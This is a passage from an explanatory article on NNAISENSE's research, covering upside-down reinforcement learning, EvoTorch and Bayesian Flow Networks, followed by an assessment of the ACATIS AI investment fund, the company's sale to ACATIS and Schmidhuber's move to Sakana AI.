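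Here *N* is the number of recorded stretches that started in state *s*, lasted *dʰ* steps and earned exactly *dʳ*, and *Nₐ* is the number of those that began with action *a*. Realistic problems have too many states to count, so a neural network learns an approximation, which can also respond to commands it has never seen. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) allows the learner to be a random forest, a collection of decision trees, instead of a neural network.

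The agent updates its command after each action. If the command is to earn 5 points in three steps and the first action earns 1, the next command is to earn 4 points in two steps. To improve, the agent keeps its best episodes in memory, trains on them and then sets a target return between their average and one standard deviation above it. If it succeeds, it adds the new episodes to memory and the next target is higher.

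Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on four standard problems, with 20 runs of each algorithm. It landed a simulated spacecraft, although one established algorithm learned faster and scored higher. In a video game about dodging fireballs, it comfortably beat both rivals. It beat two of its three rivals at making a simulated creature swim and matched the third. It did worst at balancing a double pendulum, where it learned much more slowly than the other algorithms and some runs never solved the task.

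The new method's clearest advantage came when the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each episode. It kept much of its performance, while the established algorithms mostly became unstable, slowed down or failed. This makes sense because its training examples already link an early action to the total reward that followed. The agents also responded to their commands. When the researchers requested different scores from one trained spacecraft agent, the correlation between requested and obtained scores was about 0.98. These were respectable results for a new method, but other algorithms had already solved the tasks. The method also needed a special network design, because ordinary networks were very hard to train reliably when the command was just another input.

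Chance causes a deeper problem. For example, an agent might have to choose between action A, which yields 10 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and action B, which always yields 5. The agent tries each action 1,000 times, and A yields 10 points in 100 of its trials. When the agent is then asked for 10 points in one step, only those 100 episodes match the request. All of them began with A, so the behaviour function gives A a probability of 1. The agent then chooses A every time and earns an average of 1 point, when B would have earned it 5.

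A request for 5 would have produced B, so the mistake is asking for 10. But the procedure for improvement encourages that mistake. If the memory holds the best 100 episodes, all 100 are lucky results from A and their average is 10, so the agent keeps asking for 10 however often it gets nothing. A conventional algorithm would average the results of each action and choose B.

The remedy in Schmidhuber's paper is to train the agent on expected rewards instead of the rewards it happened to receive. The examples for A would then have the value 1 and those for B the value 5, so a request for the highest known value would lead to B. When chance also affects which state comes next, the agent has to estimate expected rewards over whole sequences of actions. Schmidhuber acknowledged that this "essentially adopts central aspects" of traditional reinforcement learning, which the method was supposed to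 replace.

A different form of command also helps. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents on commands that specify a relation to the return instead of an exact amount. In the example, the command "get at least 5" would match 1,000 episodes of B and 100 of A, so the agent would choose B about 91 per cent of the time and earn an average of 4.6. With "at least 6", however, the agent would choose A again. Ashley and colleagues tested their agents only on simple choice problems and on balancing a pole on a cart.

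Srivastava and colleagues recognised the problem but argued that many practical tasks contain only limited randomness, and that an agent can often recover from bad luck by reacting to what happens next. Štrupl and colleagues later gave this argument some mathematical support in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They proved that the method's policies and results change continuously as a fully predictable environment becomes slightly random, so that, roughly, a little randomness does only a little harm. This holds both after a limited number of training rounds and in the long run. They also gave the first explicit estimates of the size of the change. For example, if A gave a reward of 10 in 99 per cent of cases, a request for 10 would still select A but would now yield 9.9 on average. This kind of guarantee is little help with the original A, which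 is far from predictable.

The idea of using reward as an input became better known through *Decision Transformer* (2021), a paper by Chen, Lu and colleagues at Berkeley, Facebook and Google. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, to predict the next action from the desired return and the preceding states and actions. The network learned from a fixed set of recordings and equalled or beat the best comparable methods on Atari games and other standard tests. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning had had most of its success in this form. Learning from recordings would suit many factories, which have years of sensor data but cannot let an untrained system experiment with the equipment.

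The Decision Transformer can still be misled by recordings that earned a high reward through luck, and it has trouble combining the best parts of different recordings. Suppose one recording shows a quick route from a warehouse door to a lift and then a slow route to the loading bay, while another shows a slow route to the lift and then a quick one to the bay. A method that learns the value of being at the lift can join the two quick halves, but one that imitates recordings according to their total reward has no example of the complete quick route. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central limitation of the approach and covers several variants designed to reduce it.

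### EvoTorch

In August 2022, NNAISENSE released EvoTorch, a library of evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms improve a group of candidate solutions by keeping what works, and they can train a control network without calculating how each weight affected the reward. A Startupticker.ch headline called EvoTorch the "world's most advanced evolutionary algorithm library". The accompanying paper, *EvoTorch* (2023), argued that the library is flexible, works well with other scientific software in Python and can run very large searches.

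One of the algorithms in EvoTorch, PGPE, stores two numbers for every weight in the network: a central value and a spread. A round of search goes like this:

1. The algorithm draws perhaps 1,000 complete sets of weights at random, most of them close to the central values.
2. It runs a network with each set in the simulator and records the total reward.
3. It moves the central values towards the sets that scored well and away from those that scored badly.
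4. It adjusts the spreads, so that the next round searches more widely where distant values did well and more narrowly where they did not.

XNES, another algorithm in the library, also learns which weights should change together. This can make the search more efficient, but the number of pairs of weights grows with the square of the number of weights, so XNES is better suited to small networks.

The second step takes most of the time, but it is easy to divide up because each candidate can be tested independently. If each simulation takes 30 seconds, 1,000 of them take more than eight hours on one processor but, in principle, only 30 seconds on 1,000 processors. Each processor needs to send back only a score. EvoTorch uses a program called Ray to distribute the work among processors or computers, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to evaluate many candidates at once on a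 graphics chip.

Despite this speed, evolutionary search often needs far more simulations than PPO. It reduces an entire episode to one score, so it doesn't learn which actions were good, whereas PPO can learn from every step. But evolutionary search works well when the reward arrives only at the end, and EvoTorch can also pursue several objectives at once, such as higher output and lower energy use. A lucky result doesn't mislead the search for long, either. In the choice between A and B, an occasional 10 would sometimes pull the search towards A, but over many rounds it would come to favour B, with its steady 5.

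## Bayesian Flow Networks, the turn to finance and the sale to ACATIS

A year after EvoTorch, NNAISENSE published the Bayesian Flow Network, a method for generating data rather than controlling machines. Alex Graves, a former DeepMind researcher, developed it with Rupesh Kumar Srivastava, Timothy Atkinson and Gomez. The method is very probably the basis of the model of financial markets that ACATIS acquired with the company two years later.

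### How a Bayesian Flow Network works

A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and produces new ones of the same kind. This is difficult because the parts of an example depend on one another, and nobody could list every combination of pixels that looks like a cat. Generative models therefore build each new example in steps.

*Bayesian Flow Networks* (Graves, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) tries to combine the strengths of autoregressive and diffusion models. An autoregressive model generates data one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the previous ones. This suits text, which has a natural order, but the pixels of an image have no such order. A diffusion model starts with random noise across the whole image and gradually removes it, so that coarse shapes appear first and details later. In 2023 diffusion models were excellent for images but had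 yet to match autoregressive models on text. Text is harder for diffusion because noise can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but can only leave a letter alone or replace it with another.

The new method adds the uncertainty to an estimate of the letter instead of to the letter itself. For each position in the text, the model stores a probability for every letter of the alphabet. All letters start equally likely, and over many steps the probabilities shift towards one of them. The letters are discrete, but their probabilities change smoothly, so the neural network always receives continuous numbers. Graves and colleagues hoped this would also let people steer text generation with techniques that already worked for images.

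They described training as an exchange between Alice, who has the data, and Bob, who is trying to guess it. One step goes like this:

1. Bob starts with a rough estimate of the data, called the input distribution, which treats every pixel or letter separately.
2. He feeds this estimate into the neural network, which considers all the parts together and returns a better one, the output distribution.
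3. Alice adds random noise to the true data. The range of messages she might send as a result is the sender distribution.
4. Bob predicts her message. He knows how much noise she uses, so he adds the same amount to the output distribution, which gives the receiver distribution.
5. Alice sends one message, and Bob uses it to update the input distribution by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

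For a continuous quantity, such as the brightness of a pixel, the last step is simple arithmetic. Bob's estimate has a mean *μ* and a precision *ρ*, which is higher when he is more certain. When he receives a noisy reading *y* with accuracy *α*, the new values are:

$$\rho' = \rho + \alpha, \qquad \mu' = \frac{\rho\mu + \alpha y}{\rho + \alpha}$$

The new mean is an average of the old mean and the reading, weighted by their reliability. Suppose Bob starts with a mean of *μ* = 0 and a precision of *ρ* = 1, and the first reading is 0.9 with an accuracy of *α* = 3. His mean rises to 0.675 and his precision to 4. A second, more accurate reading of 0.78, with *α* = 12, raises the mean to about 0.754 and the precision to 16, so the standard deviation of his estimate has fallen from 1 to 0.25.

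The accuracies add up. A single reading of 0.804, the weighted average of the two, with an accuracy of 15 would have had exactly the same effect. This saves much computing during training, because a program can jump straight to any point in the process by drawing one reading with the right total accuracy.

Bob's updates are easy to calculate only because they treat each pixel separately, so they ignore context, such as the fact that a pixel surrounded by dark pixels is probably dark too. The neural network supplies that context. Graves and colleagues called this a division of labour, in which Bayesian inference combines the evidence about each part and the network models how the parts fit together.

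Training reduces the difference between the sender and receiver distributions, which is also the number of bits Alice would need to get her messages across. A network that predicts the data well therefore compresses it well. With infinitely many tiny steps and continuous data, the training loss becomes:

$$L^{\infty}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\alpha(t)}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2\right]$$

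Here **x** is the true data, **x̂** is the network's guess at a randomly chosen time *t*, and *α(t)* is the rate at which accuracy is increasing at that time. The loss penalizes the squared error of the guess, and does so more heavily near the end, because by then Bob has good evidence.

When the trained model generates something new, there is no Alice to send messages, so the program draws a guess from the output distribution, adds noise to it and treats the result as her message. After repeating this many times, it runs the network once more and draws the finished sample. The user can choose the number of steps, and more steps give better results.

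For images, the method is close to diffusion and differs mainly in how noisy the network's inputs are. A diffusion model starts from pure noise, usually with a variance of 1, whereas a Bayesian Flow Network starts from a fixed estimate, and the variance of the mean it feeds to the network never exceeds 0.25. Graves and colleagues suggested that the cleaner inputs might speed up learning on large datasets, but had not tested this. They also argued that their method was easier to adapt to new kinds of data, because designers do not have to define a process that turns data into noise and then reverse it.

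In the 2023 results, Bayesian Flow Networks achieved likelihood scores competitive with those of other methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. On text8, a standard test of predicting text character by character, they beat every known diffusion model designed for discrete data. The theory made diffusion models the relevant comparison, but autoregressive models were stronger on text and led the field. The result did not put Bayesian Flow Networks ahead of them.

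Later research linked Bayesian Flow Networks mathematically to diffusion. *Target-Guided Bayesian Flow Networks for Quantitatively Constrained CAD Generation* (2025), which applies the method to computer-aided design, cites a proof that both approaches can be expressed as stochastic differential equations, which describe quantities that change partly at random. The practical question is therefore which approach is more convenient for a given kind of data.

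Molecules have been a popular application, probably because they combine discrete facts, such as whether an atom is carbon or oxygen, with continuous positions in space. *SculptDrug* (2025) and *Controllable 3D Molecular Generation for Structure-Based Drug Design Through Bayesian Flow Networks* (2025) both use the method to design possible drugs to fit the shape of a target protein. *Transport-Coupled Bayesian Flows for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) represents a molecule as a network of atoms and bonds. The original method has a weakness with this kind of data, because whether a bond is plausible depends on the atoms at each end, but Bob updates each atom and bond separately. *Variational Bayesian Flow Network for Graph Generation* (2026) identifies that independence as the key restriction and proposes a new version for graphs.

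Other researchers have used the method to look for anomalies in brain scans (*Unsupervised anomaly detection using Bayesian flow networks*, 2025) and to plan sequences of actions from recorded data (*Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning*, 2026). These different uses support the claim that the method is adaptable, which matters in finance, where a model may have to handle prices, company accounts and text together.

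### Quantenstein and the stock-picking fund

NNAISENSE had worked on finance long before it had this method. Gravrand (2017) reported in *Swiss start-up and German fund manager to launch AI hedge fund* that NNAISENSE and ACATIS had spent almost two years on a stock-selection system called Quantenstein. They must have started around 2015, about a year after NNAISENSE was founded. The system learned from examples that paired information about a company with the outcome it had to predict, much as the steel inspection network learned from labelled photographs. Masci, the co-founder who described it, promised "a portfolio manager which is completely automated".

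The hedge fund was supposed to follow imminently. Three months later, in June 2017, ACATIS launched an ordinary equity fund rather than a hedge fund, now called ACATIS AI Global Equities. The fund probably came out of that plan, although ACATIS does not mention Quantenstein in describing it. The AI uses figures from annual reports and the text of managers' discussions with analysts to compare companies in the same industry two at a time. It chooses the shares, while an index determines roughly how much the fund invests in each region and industry.

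ACATIS's *Investment Report June 2026* (2026) gives the fund's returns alongside those of its benchmark, the MSCI World index of shares in developed countries:

| Year | Fund | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 39.5% | 31.1% |
| 2022 | −10.7% | −12.8% |
| 2023 | 10.8% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 16.2% | 26.6% |
| 2025 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| 2026, to 31 May | 4.6% | 9.7% |

The fund beat the index in the first two years and has trailed it since. €100 invested at the start of 2021 would have grown to about €168 by the end of May 2026, against €203 in the index. Fees of about 1 per cent a year for the share class in the table explain only a small part of the gap, since the fund fell at least 6.5 points behind in each full year from 2023 to 2025. It continued to trail the index after a new selection algorithm was introduced at the end of 2024. The fund still came second out of 27 funds over five years in a 2025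 award.

A few very large American technology companies drove much of the index's growth, and in April 2026 the fund still held none of the "Magnificent Seven", which partly explains why it trailed the index. Since January 2026 ACATIS has compared the fund with a version of the index that gives every company the same weight, which greatly reduces the influence of the largest ones, but after five months the fund was still five points behind.

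These figures show how hard the problem is, but they don't isolate NNAISENSE's contribution, because ACATIS has its own AI specialists and does not say who wrote which algorithm. ACATIS (2026) told the fund's investors in April that AI could not yet learn superhuman skill in portfolio management, although it had done so in the board game Go. A Go program can play millions of games under fixed rules, whereas the market keeps changing, much of the relevant information is missing, and there is only one history to learn from. NNAISENSE's parking car had the same advantage as the Go program because it could practise in a simulator.

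### The Large Investing Model and the sale

NNAISENSE's newer system, the Large Investing Model, uses economic data, company accounts and other sources to generate scenarios of what might happen to many investments at once. ACATIS attributed the underlying technology to Graves and NNAISENSE but did not name it. Its description fits Bayesian Flow Networks and none of Graves's other published work at the company.

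Florian Trifterer, a partner at NNAISENSE, explained the model at an ACATIS conference in May 2026. According to ACATIS (2026), it produces thousands of plausible scenarios, and a separate program then looks for the portfolio with the best return for its risk. Forecasting each share separately is not enough for this. Suppose two shares each have a 10 per cent chance of losing half their value. If the risks are independent, the chance that both crash is only 1 per cent, but if the companies depend on the same customer, it could be nearly 10 per cent. Separate forecasts would be identical in both cases, but a model of the joint probabilities would show that buying both shares is riskier in the second.

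This is a sensible use of a generative model, but the model still has only one history to learn from. However many scenarios it produces, all of them will reflect that same past. If the training data contain no crisis of a certain kind, thousands of simulations may leave it out too.

ACATIS bought NNAISENSE in October 2025, gaining exclusive access to the Large Investing Model and the right to develop it. Research continued in Lugano under Gomez. The announcement gave no price, so it is unclear whether the earlier shareholders made or lost money. It credited the model with "unparalleled predictive power" but included no returns, historical simulations or comparisons with other models. ACATIS's founder, Hendrik Leber, said that it would help the firm to "continue delivering superior results", although its own AI stock-picking fund was then on course for a third year behind its index.

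ACATIS had known the company for a decade and could examine its work more closely than an outsider. Its willingness to buy is some evidence that it found the model promising. ACATIS managed about €10 billion, so even a small improvement in returns could make the model profitable without selling it to anyone else. Exclusivity also makes commercial sense because other traders would soon compete away any advantage they could all buy.

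NNAISENSE said it planned to use the model "in the near future" in a market-neutral fund. Such a fund buys some shares and bets against others, so its profits depend on choosing well rather than on the whole market rising. This would make it a demanding test of the model's predictions. ACATIS's investment reports for May and June 2026 describe several new products but no market-neutral fund, so the fund had apparently not launched by then.

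The first new product was much more cautious. On 6 May 2026 ACATIS launched an exchange-traded fund meant for the state-supported retirement accounts that Germany introduced in a law that March. According to ACATIS's *Clever vorsorgen* (2026), NNAISENSE's model builds a portfolio of about 50 companies from 300 to 350 that human managers have already examined. No company may make up more than 5 per cent of the fund. Industry weights follow the MSCI World index, people set the country weights, and the model revises the portfolio every three months.

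ACATIS's *Investment Report May 2026* (2026) presents this as a combination of "human and machine", a considerable retreat from the fully automated manager of 2017. The combination also makes the model's contribution hard to judge, because if the fund does well, the credit may belong to the people who chose the 350 companies. A fairer test would compare the model's 50 shares with equal amounts invested in all 350, but ACATIS has not published one.

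The fund is also small and new. It started with €10 million of seed money and an issue price of €25 per share. Trackinsight's *ACATIS Altersvorsorgedepot UCITS ETF* lists assets of €15 million and a price of €24.97 in late September 2026. Less than five months of returns is too short a record to distinguish skill from luck.

### From general-purpose AI to one customer

NNAISENSE described itself more narrowly over time. It emphasised general-purpose AI in 2017 and industrial inspection, modelling and control by 2020, and the announcement of ARC briefly combined the two. The company profile in the 2025 sale announcement says that NNAISENSE has developed "a groundbreaking generative AI framework for financial markets", and doesn't mention general-purpose AI or factories.

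Finance was part of the company's plan from the beginning, so the change was less abrupt than the three descriptions suggest. But in 2017 finance was one of several industries in the plan. After the sale it was the only one, and ACATIS was the only customer for the company's main product.

The sale announcement includes only one of the five founders, Gomez, in the company's current leadership. It does not mention Koutník or Masci, and it names Graves as a developer of the technology without indicating whether he still worked at the company. Steunebrink had listed General Systems Theory as his affiliation since at least 2022.

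Schmidhuber's new role is much closer to the founding plan. On 24 September 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to Sakana AI while keeping his existing posts. According to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), he will travel to Tokyo regularly and help guide its new laboratory for recursive self-improvement, where each discovery is meant to make the next one easier. The company also wants to build world models, which simulate the physical consequences of an action before a machine carries it out. It expects manufacturers to use them to plan supply chains and introduce robots without expensive trial and error. NNAISENSE once offered something very similar with its digital twins.
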